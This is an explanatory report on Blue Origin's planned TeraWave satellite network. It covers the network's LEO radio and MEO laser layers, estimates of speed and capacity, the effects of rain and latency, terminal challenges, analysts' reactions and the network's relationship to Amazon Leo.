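# TeraWave, Blue Origin's planned satellite network for data centers, companies and governments

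## What Blue Origin announced in January 2026

On 21 January 2026, Blue Origin, the rocket company of Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, announced plans for TeraWave, a satellite communications network for companies, data centers and governments. The network would have 5,408 satellites, with 5,280 in low Earth orbit (LEO), up to about 2,000 km above the ground, and 128 in medium Earth orbit (MEO), between LEO and the ring of geostationary satellites at about 36,000 km. The LEO satellites would connect customers by radio at up to 144 gigabits per second (Gbps; a gigabit is a billion bits). The MEO satellites would use lasers, at up to 6 terabits per second (Tbps), or 6,000 Gbps. Blue Origin plans to begin deployment in the fourth quarter of 2027.

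Both speeds are maximums. In its release, Blue Origin promised up to 6 Tbps "anywhere on Earth", but Stephanie Plucinsky, a company spokesperson, said in SpaceNews' *Blue Origins surprise TeraWave constellation jolts LEO broadband race*, a March 2026 magazine feature, that 6 Tbps is the capacity of one MEO satellite when it connects two points on the ground. A customer using the full rate would therefore fill a whole satellite, and 128 satellites could support at most 128 such connections at a time. Bloomberg Government's early report, *Blue Origin Unveils Satellite Service to Feed Data Center Demand* (2026), gave the speed as six terabytes per second, which is eight times too high because a byte is eight bits.

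Sources also differ on the number of customers. Blue Origin's release said "tens of thousands" of users, while the trade magazine Via Satellite reported around 100,000 customers, compared with the millions that other LEO networks aim for. SpaceNews described the 100,000 as a cap on customer sites that the company would impose to prevent congestion. If the cap counts sites, the figures may be consistent, because a bank or ministry with fifty offices would count as fifty sites.

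The text of Blue Origin's release does not give a price for the service, a total cost for the network, or the mass, size or power of either kind of satellite. It also gives no date for starting service or completing the network. The company did not say where it would build the satellites. Kratos, which covered the announcement for the satellite industry, noted that they could come from the Amazon factory that already makes satellites for Amazon's own network, or from a new plant. On the day of the announcement, GeekWire wrote that Blue Origin would "presumably" use its own New Glenn rocket, and Plucinsky later confirmed this. Blue Origin gave more detail on orbits and frequencies in a license application filed the same day as the release with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency that licenses American satellites and their radio frequencies.

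### How a satellite network carries data

A network of this kind relays data by satellite. For example, a mining company that wants to connect a remote site to the internet would have a user terminal there, an antenna that sends data by radio to a satellite overhead. The satellite either sends the data straight down to a gateway or passes it through other satellites until one has a gateway in view. A gateway is a ground station with a large antenna and a fiber connection to the terrestrial network. From there, the data travels like any other internet traffic. The reply takes the same kind of path in reverse.

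Blue Origin also offers a point-to-point service that connects two ground terminals, for instance at two data centers, without the traffic having to cross the public internet. According to Via Satellite's summary of the FCC application, the ground equipment would consist of operations centers, gateways with dish antennas, user terminals, and separate optical terminals for the lasers.

The higher its satellites fly, the fewer a network needs to cover the Earth. TeraWave's LEO satellites would fly at about 520 to 540 km, where each has only about 4% of the Earth's surface in view and crosses a customer's sky in minutes. The operator therefore needs hundreds or thousands of them, and every terminal must keep switching from one to the next. The MEO satellites would occupy five groups of orbits between roughly 8,000 and 24,200 km, according to ISS Tracker's *Blue Origin plans bespoke high-speed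 Starlink rival*. Each would have between 28% and 40% of the surface in view, so 128 can be enough for worldwide coverage.

Higher satellites add latency, the delay before data arrives. Light and radio waves travel about 300,000 km per second, so a trip up to a satellite directly overhead at 540 km and back down takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, not counting delays in the equipment. The minimum rises to 53 milliseconds at 8,000 km, 161 at 24,200 km, and about 240 for a geostationary satellite. A delay of 100 milliseconds has little effect on a file transfer between two data centers. It causes some trouble for video calls and more for software that waits for an answer before sending its next request.

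Most broadband constellations (groups of satellites that work as one system) use the Ku and Ka bands, which lie roughly between 11 and 30 gigahertz (GHz). TeraWave would serve customers in the Q/V-band, at about 37 to 52 GHz, and connect its gateways in the E-band, at 71 to 76 and 81 to 86 GHz. Higher bands have wider stretches of spectrum, which allow wider channels that carry more data, but rain and moist air absorb more of the signal.

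An optical link uses a laser beam instead of radio waves, and the beam can carry far more data and spreads far less. This works well between satellites, in a vacuum. Carlos Placido, an independent adviser and one of five analysts Via Satellite (2026) interviewed in February, called these links between satellites a proven capability, but he listed the laser link from MEO to the ground among the elements that still pose technical problems. Clouds are the most obvious obstacle for that link.

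The release also emphasizes symmetrical service, with equal upload and download speeds. Households download far more than they upload, so consumer networks give most of their capacity to downloads. But a company that copies its records every night from one data center to another needs as much upload capacity at the first site as download capacity at the second. Caleb Henry, director of research at the consultancy Quilty Space, told Via Satellite that symmetry is not typical of satellite broadband and would be hard to achieve.

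### What Blue Origin had done before

Bezos founded Blue Origin in 2000, and until this announcement it was known for its rockets and rocket engines. New Shepard, a small reusable rocket, takes passengers to the edge of space and back without entering orbit. New Glenn, a large rocket with a reusable first stage, had reached orbit twice by January 2026. One of those flights carried NASA's twin Mars-bound ESCAPADE probes, according to TechRepublic's *Bezos’ Blue Origin Reveals New Satellite Rival to Musk’s Starlink*. The second launch, two months before the TeraWave announcement, ended with the first successful landing of a New Glenn booster, according to Payload's *Blue Origin To Build an Enterprise Satcom Network*. The company was also developing lunar landers and Blue Ring, a vehicle for moving payloads in space.

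Blue Origin had never run a communications network, but it told the FCC that TeraWave was "a logical progression" from its earlier programs. That is a fair description of the launch side of the business. The rest is less familiar to Blue Origin, whose experience was with small numbers of large, very complicated machines. To run a constellation, a company must build thousands of nearly identical satellites, replace them as they wear out, get terminals to customers, and help those customers when a link fails.

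But SpaceX was also a rocket company before it built its broadband constellation, Starlink, which had more than 9,700 satellites in orbit by March 2026, according to SpaceNews. SpaceX had the advantage of a reusable rocket that already flew often, and Placido said TeraWave would have surprised him less if Blue Origin had been further along with reusing New Glenn.

Blue Origin's chief executive, Dave Limp, once oversaw Amazon's satellite project. Lindo St. Angel, who heads TeraWave, also spent 15 years at Amazon and ran hardware at Lab126, the unit behind the Kindle and the Echo speaker. That experience with consumer devices may help with designing terminals that can be produced in large numbers, though a data center terminal is much more expensive than a speaker.

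Blue Origin has taken on other communications work since January. In August 2026 it reported installing and testing the first three stations of a ground network named Quartz, with nine sites due by the end of the year. In September NASA chose the company to develop an orbiter that will relay data from Mars.

### Blue Origin, Amazon and Amazon Leo

Bezos founded both Amazon and Blue Origin, but they are separate companies and have had very different owners. Amazon is publicly traded. Bezos alone funded Blue Origin for 25 years, mostly by selling Amazon stock, according to Dina's *Bezos's Blue Origin takes outside money at $130bn* (2026). According to GeekRadar's *Blue Origin raises over $10 billion* (2026), Blue Origin announced on 7 December 2026 that it had closed its first outside funding round, and Amazon was one of the investors.

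Amazon has a constellation of its own. Amazon Leo, which went by the name Project Kuiper until November 2025, belongs to an Amazon subsidiary, Kuiper Systems, as filings that the FCC (2026) cites confirm. The two networks look like this side by side, with the figures for Amazon Leo from Via Satellite, GeekWire and SpaceNews:

| | TeraWave | Amazon Leo, first generation |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Blue Origin | Amazon |
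| Satellites planned | 5,408 | About 3,200 |
| Orbits | LEO and MEO | LEO only |
| Highest speed | 144 Gbps by radio, 6 Tbps by laser, the same in both directions | 1 Gbps down, 0.4 Gbps up |
| Intended customers | Companies, data centers, governments | Households, companies, governments |
| Position in March 2026 | License application filed | 212 satellites deployed |

Placido described Amazon Leo as mainly a "last-mile" network, one that brings a connection to the building where somebody uses it. To Placido, TeraWave looks more like "middle-mile" or backbone infrastructure, which carries the combined traffic of many users between local networks and large hubs. Jean-Baptiste Thépaut of the consultancy Novaspace reached a similar view based on the equipment. He argued that terminals for the Q/V-band and for lasers will be large and expensive, which alone should keep TeraWave out of the market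 for cheap, compact antennas.

TeraWave and Amazon Leo have some of the same target customers, although Blue Origin says TeraWave "will not be competing with Amazon Leo". Tim Farrar, founder of the consultancy TMF Associates, told GeekWire on the day of the announcement that the designs differ greatly but the target customers in business and government overlap. The overlap has since grown. On 3 December Amazon (2026) described a second generation of Leo, with larger and more powerful satellites, and listed among its customers large enterprises and governments that want to move large amounts of data. Blue Origin describes its own market in similar terms. Amazon has published no speed near 6 Tbps for these satellites, so TeraWave's laser service is still distinct from Leo, but its radio service may not be.

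Amazon is also one of Blue Origin's biggest launch customers. By its own count, it already had 24 New Glenn launches on order (Novaspace had earlier counted 27), and the December contract adds 120 more from 2029. Armand Musey, founder of the advisory firm Summit Ridge Group, had warned in SpaceNews of a conflict of interest, because every New Glenn launch used for TeraWave satellites is unavailable for Amazon's. Amazon's constellation is behind schedule because of a shortage of launches, and it lost 40 satellites in November when a United Launch Alliance rocket failed (Neenan, 2026, *Amazon Locks in 120 More Launches with Blue Origin*).

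In January, Farrar wondered whether TeraWave was a negotiating move. Bezos might want to press Amazon's managers to keep investing in space or to hand Leo over to Blue Origin, or he might want other work for New Glenn in case Amazon cut back. In December, Amazon ordered far more launches than before, which makes the last explanation less plausible now but is little evidence of what Bezos intended in January. Farrar thought a merger of the two networks made the most sense in the end, but that remains speculation, and Amazon signed the new contract as the owner of Leo.

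### First reactions

The announcement surprised most of the industry. When Via Satellite asked its analysts to rate their surprise from 1 to 10, Thépaut answered 9, Placido about 8 and Henry 5. Daniel Welch of Valour Consultancy was not really surprised, because he had expected somebody to follow Starlink. The British site ISPreview opened *Jeff Bezos to Launch 2nd Satellite Broadband Service with 6Tbps Speeds, TeraWave* (2026) with "Talk about confusing", referring to Bezos having a second network alongside his first.

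Henry gave a lower score because a reusable rocket is expensive to develop and earns the money back only if it flies often. So far only SpaceX has managed that, because Starlink gave it a steady supply of its own satellites to launch. On this view, Blue Origin needed a constellation eventually, and it was odd that the company took so long. TechSpot, relaying a report by Ars Technica, raised another possible motive, that TeraWave could carry traffic for data centers in orbit.

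There was also concern that Blue Origin already had too much to do. It had to deliver a Moon program and carry out launches for Amazon, the satellite operator Eutelsat and others on a large rocket that had flown only twice. SpaceNews wrote of a "crowded portfolio of major programs", and Thépaut expected some delay. Nine days after the TeraWave announcement, Blue Origin said it would stop New Shepard flights for at least two years and shift the resources to its work on landing people on the Moon. This gives the concern some support, because the company was evidently short enough of people or money to suspend a working service, though it gave the Moon rather than TeraWave as the reason.

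Musey was blunter and told SpaceNews "I am not convinced it's real", chiefly because there are too few rockets. Henry called TeraWave "a paper constellation" and predicted no significant launches before the 2030s, partly because broadband constellations usually take five to ten years to bring into operation and partly because the design includes so much unproven technology. He said launches could come sooner only if Blue Origin had started work years before announcing the network. The company did not say in its release when the work began.

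## The radio layer: 5,280 low satellites and up to 144 Gbps per customer

Most TeraWave customers would connect by radio through the LEO satellites. Suppose the mining company with the remote site wants to send a day's survey data to its head office. The terminal at the mine sends the data to a satellite at 47.2 to 51.4 GHz, in the Q/V-band. If that satellite has a gateway in view, it sends the data down at 71 to 76 GHz, in the E-band. Otherwise, lasers carry the data from satellite to satellite until one can reach a gateway. The head office's reply goes up from the gateway at 81 to 86 GHz and comes down to the mine at 37.5 to 42 GHz. Each direction has its own frequencies so that an antenna can receive a faint signal while it transmits a strong one.

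The FCC's *Applications Accepted for Filing* (2026), a public notice from February, lists the exact ranges. Blue Origin also asked for small slices of the Ka-band and the S-band. Space Intel Report (2026) reproduced a table from the application that divides all the bands among customer links, gateways and telemetry, the signals an operator uses to track and control its satellites. The Ka-band slices are 500 MHz wide in each direction and the S-band slices are less than 100 MHz wide, so they could add very little to a 144 Gbps service.

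The 5,280 satellites would fly in three shells between 520 and 540 km. A shell is a group of satellites with the same altitude and inclination, which is the tilt of the orbit relative to the equator (*Starlink Constellation*, 2026). Each shell has multiple orbital planes, in which satellites follow one another around the Earth. At 530 km, a satellite circles the Earth in about 95 minutes. If a terminal needs the satellite to be at least 25° above the horizon, clear of most trees and buildings, it could use that satellite for little more than four minutes at a time.

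*On the LEO Satellite Constellation Design for North Atlantic Coverage* (2026) explains that the number of satellites a customer can choose from depends on their altitude and on this minimum angle. With all 5,280 in orbit, a site would have on average about 27 satellites more than 25° above the horizon, and about 10 above 40°. The real number varies with latitude because satellites bunch up near the northern and southern limits of their orbits. A shell with an inclination of 60° is therefore densest around 60° north and south, and it does not cover the poles.

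### How much data fits in a radio band

Bandwidth is the width of the frequency range a signal occupies. TeraWave's downlink to customers would run from 37.5 to 42.0 GHz, a bandwidth of 4.5 GHz. The satellites can use this range twice by sending signals with two polarizations, the directions in which radio waves vibrate. An antenna can send one signal on vertically vibrating waves and another on horizontally vibrating waves at the same frequency, and the receiver can separate them. This would give TeraWave the equivalent of 9 GHz.

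Spectral efficiency is the number of bits per second that a link carries in each hertz of bandwidth. A transmitter encodes data by switching a radio wave between different states, each with its own strength and timing. With 16 possible states, each stands for 4 bits. With 65,536 states, each would stand for 16 bits, but the states would be so similar that noise would make them hard to tell apart. This noise comes from the receiver's electronics, the warm ground and air, and other transmitters.

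In 1948 the American mathematician Claude Shannon worked out the highest speed that a link can reach without errors:

C = B log2(1 + S/N)

C is the speed in bits per second, B is the bandwidth in hertz, and S/N is the signal-to-noise ratio, which is signal power divided by noise power. Engineers usually give this ratio in decibels (dB), where 10 dB means a factor of 10, 20 dB a factor of 100, and 3 dB a factor of about 2. Because of the logarithm, an operator must roughly double the signal power for each extra bit per second per hertz. Gaining speed by adding bandwidth takes much less power, which is the main reason to move to higher bands. *Toward the Internet of Space Things* (Aliaga, Masihi and colleagues, 2026) describes the satellite industry's move to these bands as slow but persistent.

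However, a wide band does not guarantee a fast connection. *A Brief Overview of Non-Terrestrial Networks (Updated 2026)* (2026) warns against mixing up the spectrum a regulator allocates, the bandwidth a signal occupies, the capacity of a beam and the speed a customer gets. The customer's speed also depends on the weather, the satellite's position, the gateway and how many others share the beam.

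### Could one link carry 144 Gbps?

The following calculation, which is not Blue Origin's, applies Shannon's formula to the bands in the application. It generously assumes that the signal fills each band completely in both polarizations.

| | Satellite to customer | Customer to satellite | To or from a gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrum | 4.5 GHz | 4 GHz | 5 GHz each way |
| With two polarizations | 9 GHz | 8 GHz | 10 GHz |
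| Bits per second per hertz for 144 Gbps | 16 | 18 | 14.4 |
| Lowest signal-to-noise ratio for this | 48 dB | 54 dB | 43 dB |
| Speed at 4 bits per second per hertz | 36 Gbps | 32 Gbps | 40 Gbps |
| Links needed for 144 Gbps at that rate | 4 | 5 | 4 |

A ratio of 48 dB means that the signal is about 65,000 times as strong as the noise. DVB-S2X, a standard widely used by satellite operators, reaches at most about 6 bits per second per hertz, which requires about 20 dB. More transmitter power would not be enough to close the gap, because amplifiers distort the signal slightly and some of each polarization leaks into the other. If a thousandth of the power leaks, which is good for an antenna, the ratio cannot rise above 30 dB however strong the signal is. Receivers can subtract part of the leakage, but 144 Gbps on a single link still looks out of reach for a commercial service.

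At 4 bits per second per hertz, a link needs a signal-to-noise ratio of only 12 dB, or about 1/4,400 as much signal power. One satellite could then send a customer 36 Gbps, and four together could send exactly 144 Gbps. This match suggests that the design may use four satellites per customer, but 144 divides evenly in many ways. For example, at 6 bits per second per hertz, the uplink would carry 48 Gbps, and three such links would also total 144 Gbps.

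Blue Origin's wording could mean that each customer uses several satellites. Its release said that customers can each access up to 144 Gbps "using Q/V-band links from a constellation of 5,280 LEO satellites". The plurals "links" and "satellites" may only reflect that there are many customers. But Blue Origin also said that customers could choose their "throughput and physical presence" as their needs change, which would make sense if a customer could add terminals to get more speed.

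On the day of the announcement, SatNews (2026) described 144 Gbps as the rate of one satellite, and four days later as the speed of an individual customer's connection. Blue Origin's own statements support the second description. Reaching 144 Gbps per satellite is easier than reaching it per customer, because a satellite can point several beams at different places and reuse the same frequencies in each. Four beams of 36 Gbps would give the satellite a total of 144 Gbps, but a customer in one of them would get at most 36 Gbps.

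Enough satellites would be in view to serve one customer with four at a time. Since they would all transmit on the same frequencies, they would have to be far enough apart for the terminal to distinguish their signals. The customer would need four dishes that each follow a satellite, or a flat antenna that forms and steers several beams electronically. By this calculation, full speed in both directions would require five links because the uplink band is narrower. The satellites would also have to send the traffic onward, so a customer sending 144 Gbps to the internet would use about four gateway links.

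Giving every customer this speed at once is much harder. If 100,000 sites each used 144 Gbps at the same time, the network would have to deliver 14,400 Tbps. With one 36 Gbps beam per satellite, it could deliver about 190 Tbps, or 1.9 Gbps per site. Each satellite would need an average of 76 such beams to meet that demand, and more in practice, because satellites spend much of their time over oceans and other places with few customers.

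Ordinary networks handle this by selling more capacity than they have, since few customers use their full speed at the same moment. But Plucinsky told SpaceNews that TeraWave customers would get "reserved speeds" rather than shared capacity. If so, most reservations would have to be far below 144 Gbps. The release mentions "multigigabit user connections", which is probably a better guide to what a typical site would get. With eight beams per satellite, for instance, the average would be about 15 Gbps per site, compared with a maximum of 1 Gbps for Amazon Leo's first generation.

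### Rain

Raindrops absorb and scatter radio waves, and the effect grows as the wavelength shrinks toward the size of a drop. At 40 GHz the wavelength is 7.5 mm, against 25 mm at 12 GHz. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that coordinates the use of radio, publishes a standard formula for this loss in its Recommendation P.838. For horizontally polarized waves it gives about these values:

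| Frequency | Typical use | Loss per km in moderate rain (5 mm per hour) | Loss per km in heavy rain (25 mm per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 GHz | Ku-band downlinks | 0.2 dB | 1.1 dB |
| 20 GHz | Ka-band downlinks | 0.5 dB | 2.8 dB |
| 40 GHz | TeraWave, satellite to customer | 1.8 dB | 7.2 dB |
| 50 GHz | TeraWave, customer to satellite | 2.4 dB | 8.9 dB |
| 80 GHz | TeraWave gateways | 3.7 dB | 11.6 dB |

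A signal that crosses 3 km of heavy rain loses about 3 dB at 12 GHz, or half its power. At 40 GHz it loses about 22 dB, or more than 99%. The path through the rain is also longer when the satellite is lower in the sky. At 25° above the horizon, the signal crosses more than 7 km of a rain layer 3 km deep, if the rain is that widespread. A customer who uses four satellites at once would usually have some of them at low angles, where the loss is greatest.

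Shannon's formula gives a theoretical limit of about 60 Gbps for a downlink with a comfortable signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB in clear weather. Moderate rain along 3 km of the path lowers the limit to about 44 Gbps, a drop few customers would notice. Heavy rain lowers it to less than 7 Gbps. Actual limits in rain would be somewhat lower, because rain is warm and adds radio noise.

In much of northern Europe, rain of 25 mm per hour or more falls for roughly an hour a year, so a service that failed only during such rain would be available about 99.99% of the time. In the wet tropics, rain this heavy can fall for tens of hours a year. A network with worldwide customers would therefore have to offer different guarantees in different climates, or build in a large reserve for the wettest ones.

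Operators have several ways to limit the effect of rain. With power control, the transmitter raises its power when it rains. This works for a loss of a few decibels, but making up for 22 dB would take about 150 times the normal power. With adaptive coding and modulation, the link switches to fewer signal states and adds more error-correcting data, so it slows down instead of failing. That is useful for an office that can wait for its files, but it doesn't fit well with a promise of reserved speed. Blue Origin would have to reserve only the speed a link can sustain in bad weather, or hold spare capacity for customers under a storm.

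Rain would affect gateways the most, because they would use the highest frequencies, but Blue Origin has a better remedy for them. It can choose where to put them and build them in pairs, far enough apart that one storm rarely covers both. If rain interrupts each gateway independently for 0.5% of the year, or about 44 hours, both are out at once for about 13 minutes a year. The laser links between satellites also help, because a satellite over a storm can pass its traffic to another one above a dry gateway.

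A customer with one building can't do this. Switching to another satellite helps when the rain is on one side of the site, but not when the storm is directly overhead, because every path then passes through the rain. The customer could put a second terminal several kilometers away and connect it by fiber. A bank might pay for that, but a remote mine probably would not.

Jean-Baptiste Thépaut of Novaspace told Via Satellite that resilience to rain would be the network's main challenge. He imagined data centers using lasers as their main link and the Q/V-band as a fallback. The fallback would work under dry cloud, which blocks a laser but has little effect on radio. In a rainstorm, though, the customer could lose the laser and most of the radio speed together. In its application, Blue Origin presented TeraWave as a remedy for brief outages that fiber networks are "often not engineered" to avoid.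 TeraWave could still help with these as a second connection alongside fiber, because a cut cable and a heavy storm seldom happen at the same time, but it is less suitable as a customer's only connection.

### What has flown, and who makes the terminals

The E-band is the most proven part of the design. SpaceX has used it for links between satellites and gateways since introducing a larger Starlink model in 2023, and had launched more than 8,000 of those larger satellites by the end of October 2026. Mobile phone companies also use the band to connect their towers, so manufacturers already make many of the parts.

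In space, the Q/V-band has been used mostly on a few large geostationary satellites. Alphasat, launched in 2013, carried a European experiment to measure losses in the band and test remedies such as adaptive coding. Jupiter 3, a broadband satellite that the American operator Hughes launched in 2023, uses the band to connect with its gateways, while its customers use the Ka-band. This is much easier than Blue Origin's plan, which would have to put Q/V-band equipment at up to 100,000 customer sites. Hughes needs a limited number of gateway antennas and can use large dishes maintained by trained staff.

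Two other operators have proposed similar constellations but have not launched them. OneWeb asked the FCC (2017) for nearly the same frequencies for 2,000 satellites. Telesat, a Canadian operator, asked the FCC (2021) for exactly the same Q/V-band ranges that Blue Origin now wants, for 1,671 satellites. OneWeb built its present network in the Ku and Ka bands, and Telesat chose the Ka-band for Lightspeed, its planned constellation. Both experienced operators preferred to start with equipment they could buy, but they also had trouble raising money, so their choices do not prove that the Q/V-band is unsuitable for customers.

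Manik Vinnakota, Telesat's vice president of products and customer experience, told SpaceNews in March that the "user terminal ecosystem for these bands does not exist today" and that the terminals would probably need a lot of power. Telesat has an interest in saying this because it would compete with TeraWave for some customers, but analysts without that interest largely agree. Caleb Henry of Quilty Space said that Q/V-band is not yet standard in the industry and that customer-ready equipment will take significant one-off engineering. Daniel Welch of Valour Consultancy wondered how quickly suppliers could make enough terminals. Carlos Placido, the independent adviser, also saw terminal availability as a problem, though he thought Blue Origin could speed up the band's development for the whole industry.

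Symmetrical service makes the terminal harder to build. On a consumer network, the customer's antenna sends only a weak, slow signal. A TeraWave terminal would have to send as fast as it receives, in a narrower band and at a higher frequency, where rain weakens the signal more. Even in clear weather, oxygen absorbs radio waves, starting near 50 GHz and strongly around 60 GHz. Amplifiers at these frequencies also waste much of their electricity as heat. To send at full speed through several satellites, a customer would need several of these transmitters.

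At a higher frequency, a dish of the same size focuses its beam more tightly. A 60 cm dish has a beam about 3° wide at 12 GHz and less than 1° wide at 40 GHz. More of the power then reaches the satellite, and less of it interferes with other networks. But the dish must point more accurately as it follows a satellite across the sky, even in strong wind.

Blue Origin told the FCC that its engineers have the expertise to develop both satellites and ground terminals, according to ISS Tracker. In its release, the company said customers could install the terminals quickly anywhere in the world, but it did not give their size, price or power consumption. In 2026 it began installing its Quartz ground stations, which Boyle (2026), in *Blue Origin unveils its Quartz network of ground stations*, described as support for the company's missions in low Earth orbit and beyond. They are not evidence of progress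 on TeraWave's gateways, because stations of that kind exchange data with individual spacecraft, while the gateways would have to connect thousands of satellites to the internet.

### How long the data takes

At 530 km, the one-way trip takes about 3.5 milliseconds if the satellite is directly overhead. If the satellite is only 25° above the horizon for both the customer and the gateway, the path is about twice as long and takes just over 7 milliseconds. A request and its reply need two such trips, so they take at least 7 to about 14.5 milliseconds, plus the time added by the equipment and the terrestrial network. Aliaga and colleagues put the latency of today's LEO constellations at less than 10 milliseconds, which is in line with a one-way trip through one TeraWave satellite.

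Over long distances, data could travel from satellite to satellite by laser instead of coming down at the nearest gateway. Light moves through glass fiber only about two-thirds as fast as through space, so the satellite route can be faster even though it is longer. Between New York and London, about 5,570 km apart, light would need about 28 milliseconds in a perfectly straight fiber and about 24 by way of the LEO satellites. The two routes would take the same time at a distance of about 2,500 km. Actual times would be longer because cables take detours, the path between satellites zigzags, and each satellite adds some delay as it handles the data.

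The advantage disappears if the traffic goes through the MEO satellites. A satellite engineer who spoke to SpaceNews anonymously understood the filing to mean that the MEO layer would relay traffic between LEO satellites. That detour would take at least 53 milliseconds one way, even through the lowest MEO satellites.

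## The laser layer: 128 higher satellites and up to 6 Tbps

TeraWave's fastest service would use lasers instead of radio. A telescope at one data center would send data to one of the 128 MEO satellites, which would relay it to a telescope at another data center at up to 6 Tbps. The MEO satellites, in five shells between about 8,000 and 24,200 km, would also have laser links to the LEO satellites.

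### Why the satellites would fly so high

At an average site, 16 to 26 of the 128 satellites would be more than 25° above the horizon, depending on how Blue Origin divides them among the shells. About 27 of the 5,280 LEO satellites would be that high. The higher orbits would therefore give a customer nearly as much choice with about a fortieth as many satellites.

Each satellite also stays in view longer. One that passes overhead at 8,000 km remains more than 25° above the horizon for over an hour, and one at 24,200 km for over four hours, compared with about four minutes in LEO. Longer passes help laser links because the two telescopes need time to find each other. *Operations and Results from the 200 Gbps TBIRD Laser Communication Mission* (Riesing, Schieler and colleagues, 2023) reports that this took about 20 seconds for TBIRD, a small NASA satellite launched in 2022 to test laser downlinks.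 A terminal following LEO satellites would have to repeat the process every few minutes. To avoid a gap, it would need a second telescope that locks on to the next satellite before the first one leaves.

A single high satellite can also connect distant places. With the same 25° limit, a satellite at 8,000 km could link two terminals up to about 9,200 km apart, and one at 24,200 km could link terminals up to about 12,000 km apart. Either distance is more than enough for a direct link between New York and London.

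The main disadvantage for customers is latency. A one-way trip through a satellite directly overhead takes at least 53 milliseconds at an altitude of 8,000 km and 161 milliseconds at 24,200 km. If the satellite is only 25° above the horizon at both ends, the trip takes about 70 and 182 milliseconds, respectively. A bank that keeps two databases synchronized would notice these delays, because each update has to wait for a reply from the other database.

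The satellites would also need more protection from radiation. Much of MEO lies within the Van Allen belts, where the Earth's magnetic field traps fast charged particles that damage electronics and gradually darken some kinds of optical fiber. Carmel Ortiz of the satellite operator SES told SpaceNews that MEO is "a tough orbit, from a radiation standpoint". Radiation adds to the cost of a MEO satellite, but SES has run broadband satellites at about 8,000 km for more than a decade, and GPS satellites at about 20,200 km often last longer than that.

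### What the 6 Tbps refers to

The clearest statement of what the 6 Tbps figure means comes from Blue Origin spokesperson Stephanie Plucinsky, who said it is the capacity of one MEO satellite. Blue Origin wrote in its release that up to 6 Tbps "can be accessed via optical links from 128 MEO satellites", which could describe the whole layer, each satellite or each customer. Chief executive Dave Limp's description, "6 Tbps point-to-point capacity", as reported by ISS Tracker, is also ambiguous.

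If the 6 Tbps figure applies to each satellite, the 128 satellites would have a combined capacity of 768 Tbps, though some of them would always be over empty ocean. If 60 customers shared one satellite equally, each would get 100 Gbps, less than the maximum of the radio service.

Plucinsky did not specify in the statement whether one laser beam would carry the full rate. Jean-Baptiste Thépaut of Novaspace spoke of "a single 6 Tbps laser link", but a satellite could also use several telescopes and combine their speeds. It is also unclear whether the 6 Tbps applies to each direction or to both together. Blue Origin promises symmetrical speeds of up to 6 Tbps, which suggests 6 Tbps each way, so the satellite would have to receive 12 Tbps in total and send 12 Tbps. If the figure covered both directions together, each end could send only 3 Tbps.

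The satellite engineer who spoke to SpaceNews anonymously thought each MEO satellite would be a "bent pipe", which sends data back down without passing it to another MEO satellite. In that case, a direct connection could be at most 9,200 to 12,000 km long, the distance one satellite can span. If data passed through two MEO satellites, the connection would use capacity on both, so the network could support fewer connections at full speed.

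### From data to light and back

The transmitter starts with a steady infrared beam, usually at a wavelength of about 1.5 micrometers. Long-distance fiber cables use the same wavelength, so satellite builders can buy parts that the telecom industry already makes in large numbers. A modulator then changes the light wave billions of times a second to represent the data. TBIRD's transmitter shifted the wave to one of four timings, each representing two bits. It did this separately in two polarizations, so it sent four bits at a time.

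One wavelength can carry only so much data, but a laser beam can contain many wavelengths, each carrying its own data. Prisms or similar devices combine them at one end and separate them at the other. Sixty wavelengths of 100 Gbps or 15 of 400 Gbps would make 6 Tbps, though these are illustrations and not Blue Origin's design. At a spacing common in fiber networks, 60 wavelengths would occupy about 3,000 GHz, more than 600 times the width of TeraWave's radio downlink to customers. This extra bandwidth is the main reason a laser can carry so much more data than a radio link. The FCC does not license laser light, and its notice on TeraWave lists only radio bands.

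An amplifier strengthens the combined light, and a telescope sends it out as a narrow beam. TBIRD's beam was about 0.02° wide, so it made a spot about 200 m across from 530 km up. From 8,000 km, the same beam would make a spot 3 km across, and most of the light would miss the receiver. A 200 m spot from that height would require a beam about 0.0014° wide. A telescope less than 10 cm across can produce a beam that narrow, but aiming the beam is difficult.

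Caton and Bergin calculate in *TerraWave enters the scene with lasers and game-changing data speeds* that an error of 0.1° would move the beam by about 14 km at 8,000 km and 42 km at 24,200 km. They write that customers' terminals would have to track the satellites with "sub-degree accuracy". That understates the precision needed, because with a 200 m spot even an error of a thousandth of a degree would lose much of the light.

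The two ends of a laser link use beacons to find each other. China in Space's *Engineers Achieve One Gigabit Laser Link With Geostationary Satellite* describes how a telescope in Yunnan searched for a faint beacon from the satellite, then sent out its own, which the satellite found shortly afterward. After contact, each end keeps measuring the direction of the incoming light and correcting its aim. A motor turns the telescope, and a small, fast mirror makes the fine adjustments.

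The ground terminal also has to aim ahead of the satellite. Light takes about 27 milliseconds to come down from 8,000 km and as long to go back up. The satellite moves about 280 m during that round trip, so a beam 200 m wide would miss it if aimed at where it appears to be.

At the other end, a telescope gathers the light and focuses it into a fiber with a core about a hundredth of a millimeter wide. The receiver amplifies the light, separates the wavelengths and compares each one with light from a laser in the receiver to read the data. Yannik Horst of the Swiss university ETH Zurich says in the ETH Board's *Lasers enable internet backbone via satellite* that his team's encoding needs only about four particles of light per bit. At that sensitivity, a receiver would need about three millionths of a watt of light for 6 Tbps.

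If part of a message is lost, the sender can transmit it again. TBIRD's receiver confirmed each block of data over a slow uplink, and the satellite resent any unconfirmed block. This would be harder for TeraWave because confirmations take longer to reach a MEO satellite. At 6 Tbps, a satellite would send about 40 gigabytes before the first confirmation arrived if it were at an altitude of 8,000 km, and about 120 gigabytes at 24,200 km. It would have to store all of this data in case some had to be resent.

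### Links between satellites and links through the air

Nothing blocks a laser beam between satellites. SpaceX routinely uses lasers to pass data among thousands of Starlink satellites, at up to 200 Gbps per laser. Europe's data relay system has used them since 2016 to connect LEO satellites with geostationary ones more than 35,000 km away, at 1.8 Gbps. Those distances are longer than most of TeraWave's links would be, but both systems' rates are far below the up to 6 Tbps planned for TeraWave.

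Laser links have been used less in MEO. "No one has solved the space-to-space data links in MEO," said John Plumb of the satellite maker K2 Space in *Space Force taps K2 satellites to test laser communications for missile-defense* (2026). He mentioned the longer distances and the radiation, though the European system suggests that distance alone is not the obstacle. K2 plans to test such links and would benefit from being first, so he has a reason to stress the difficulty.

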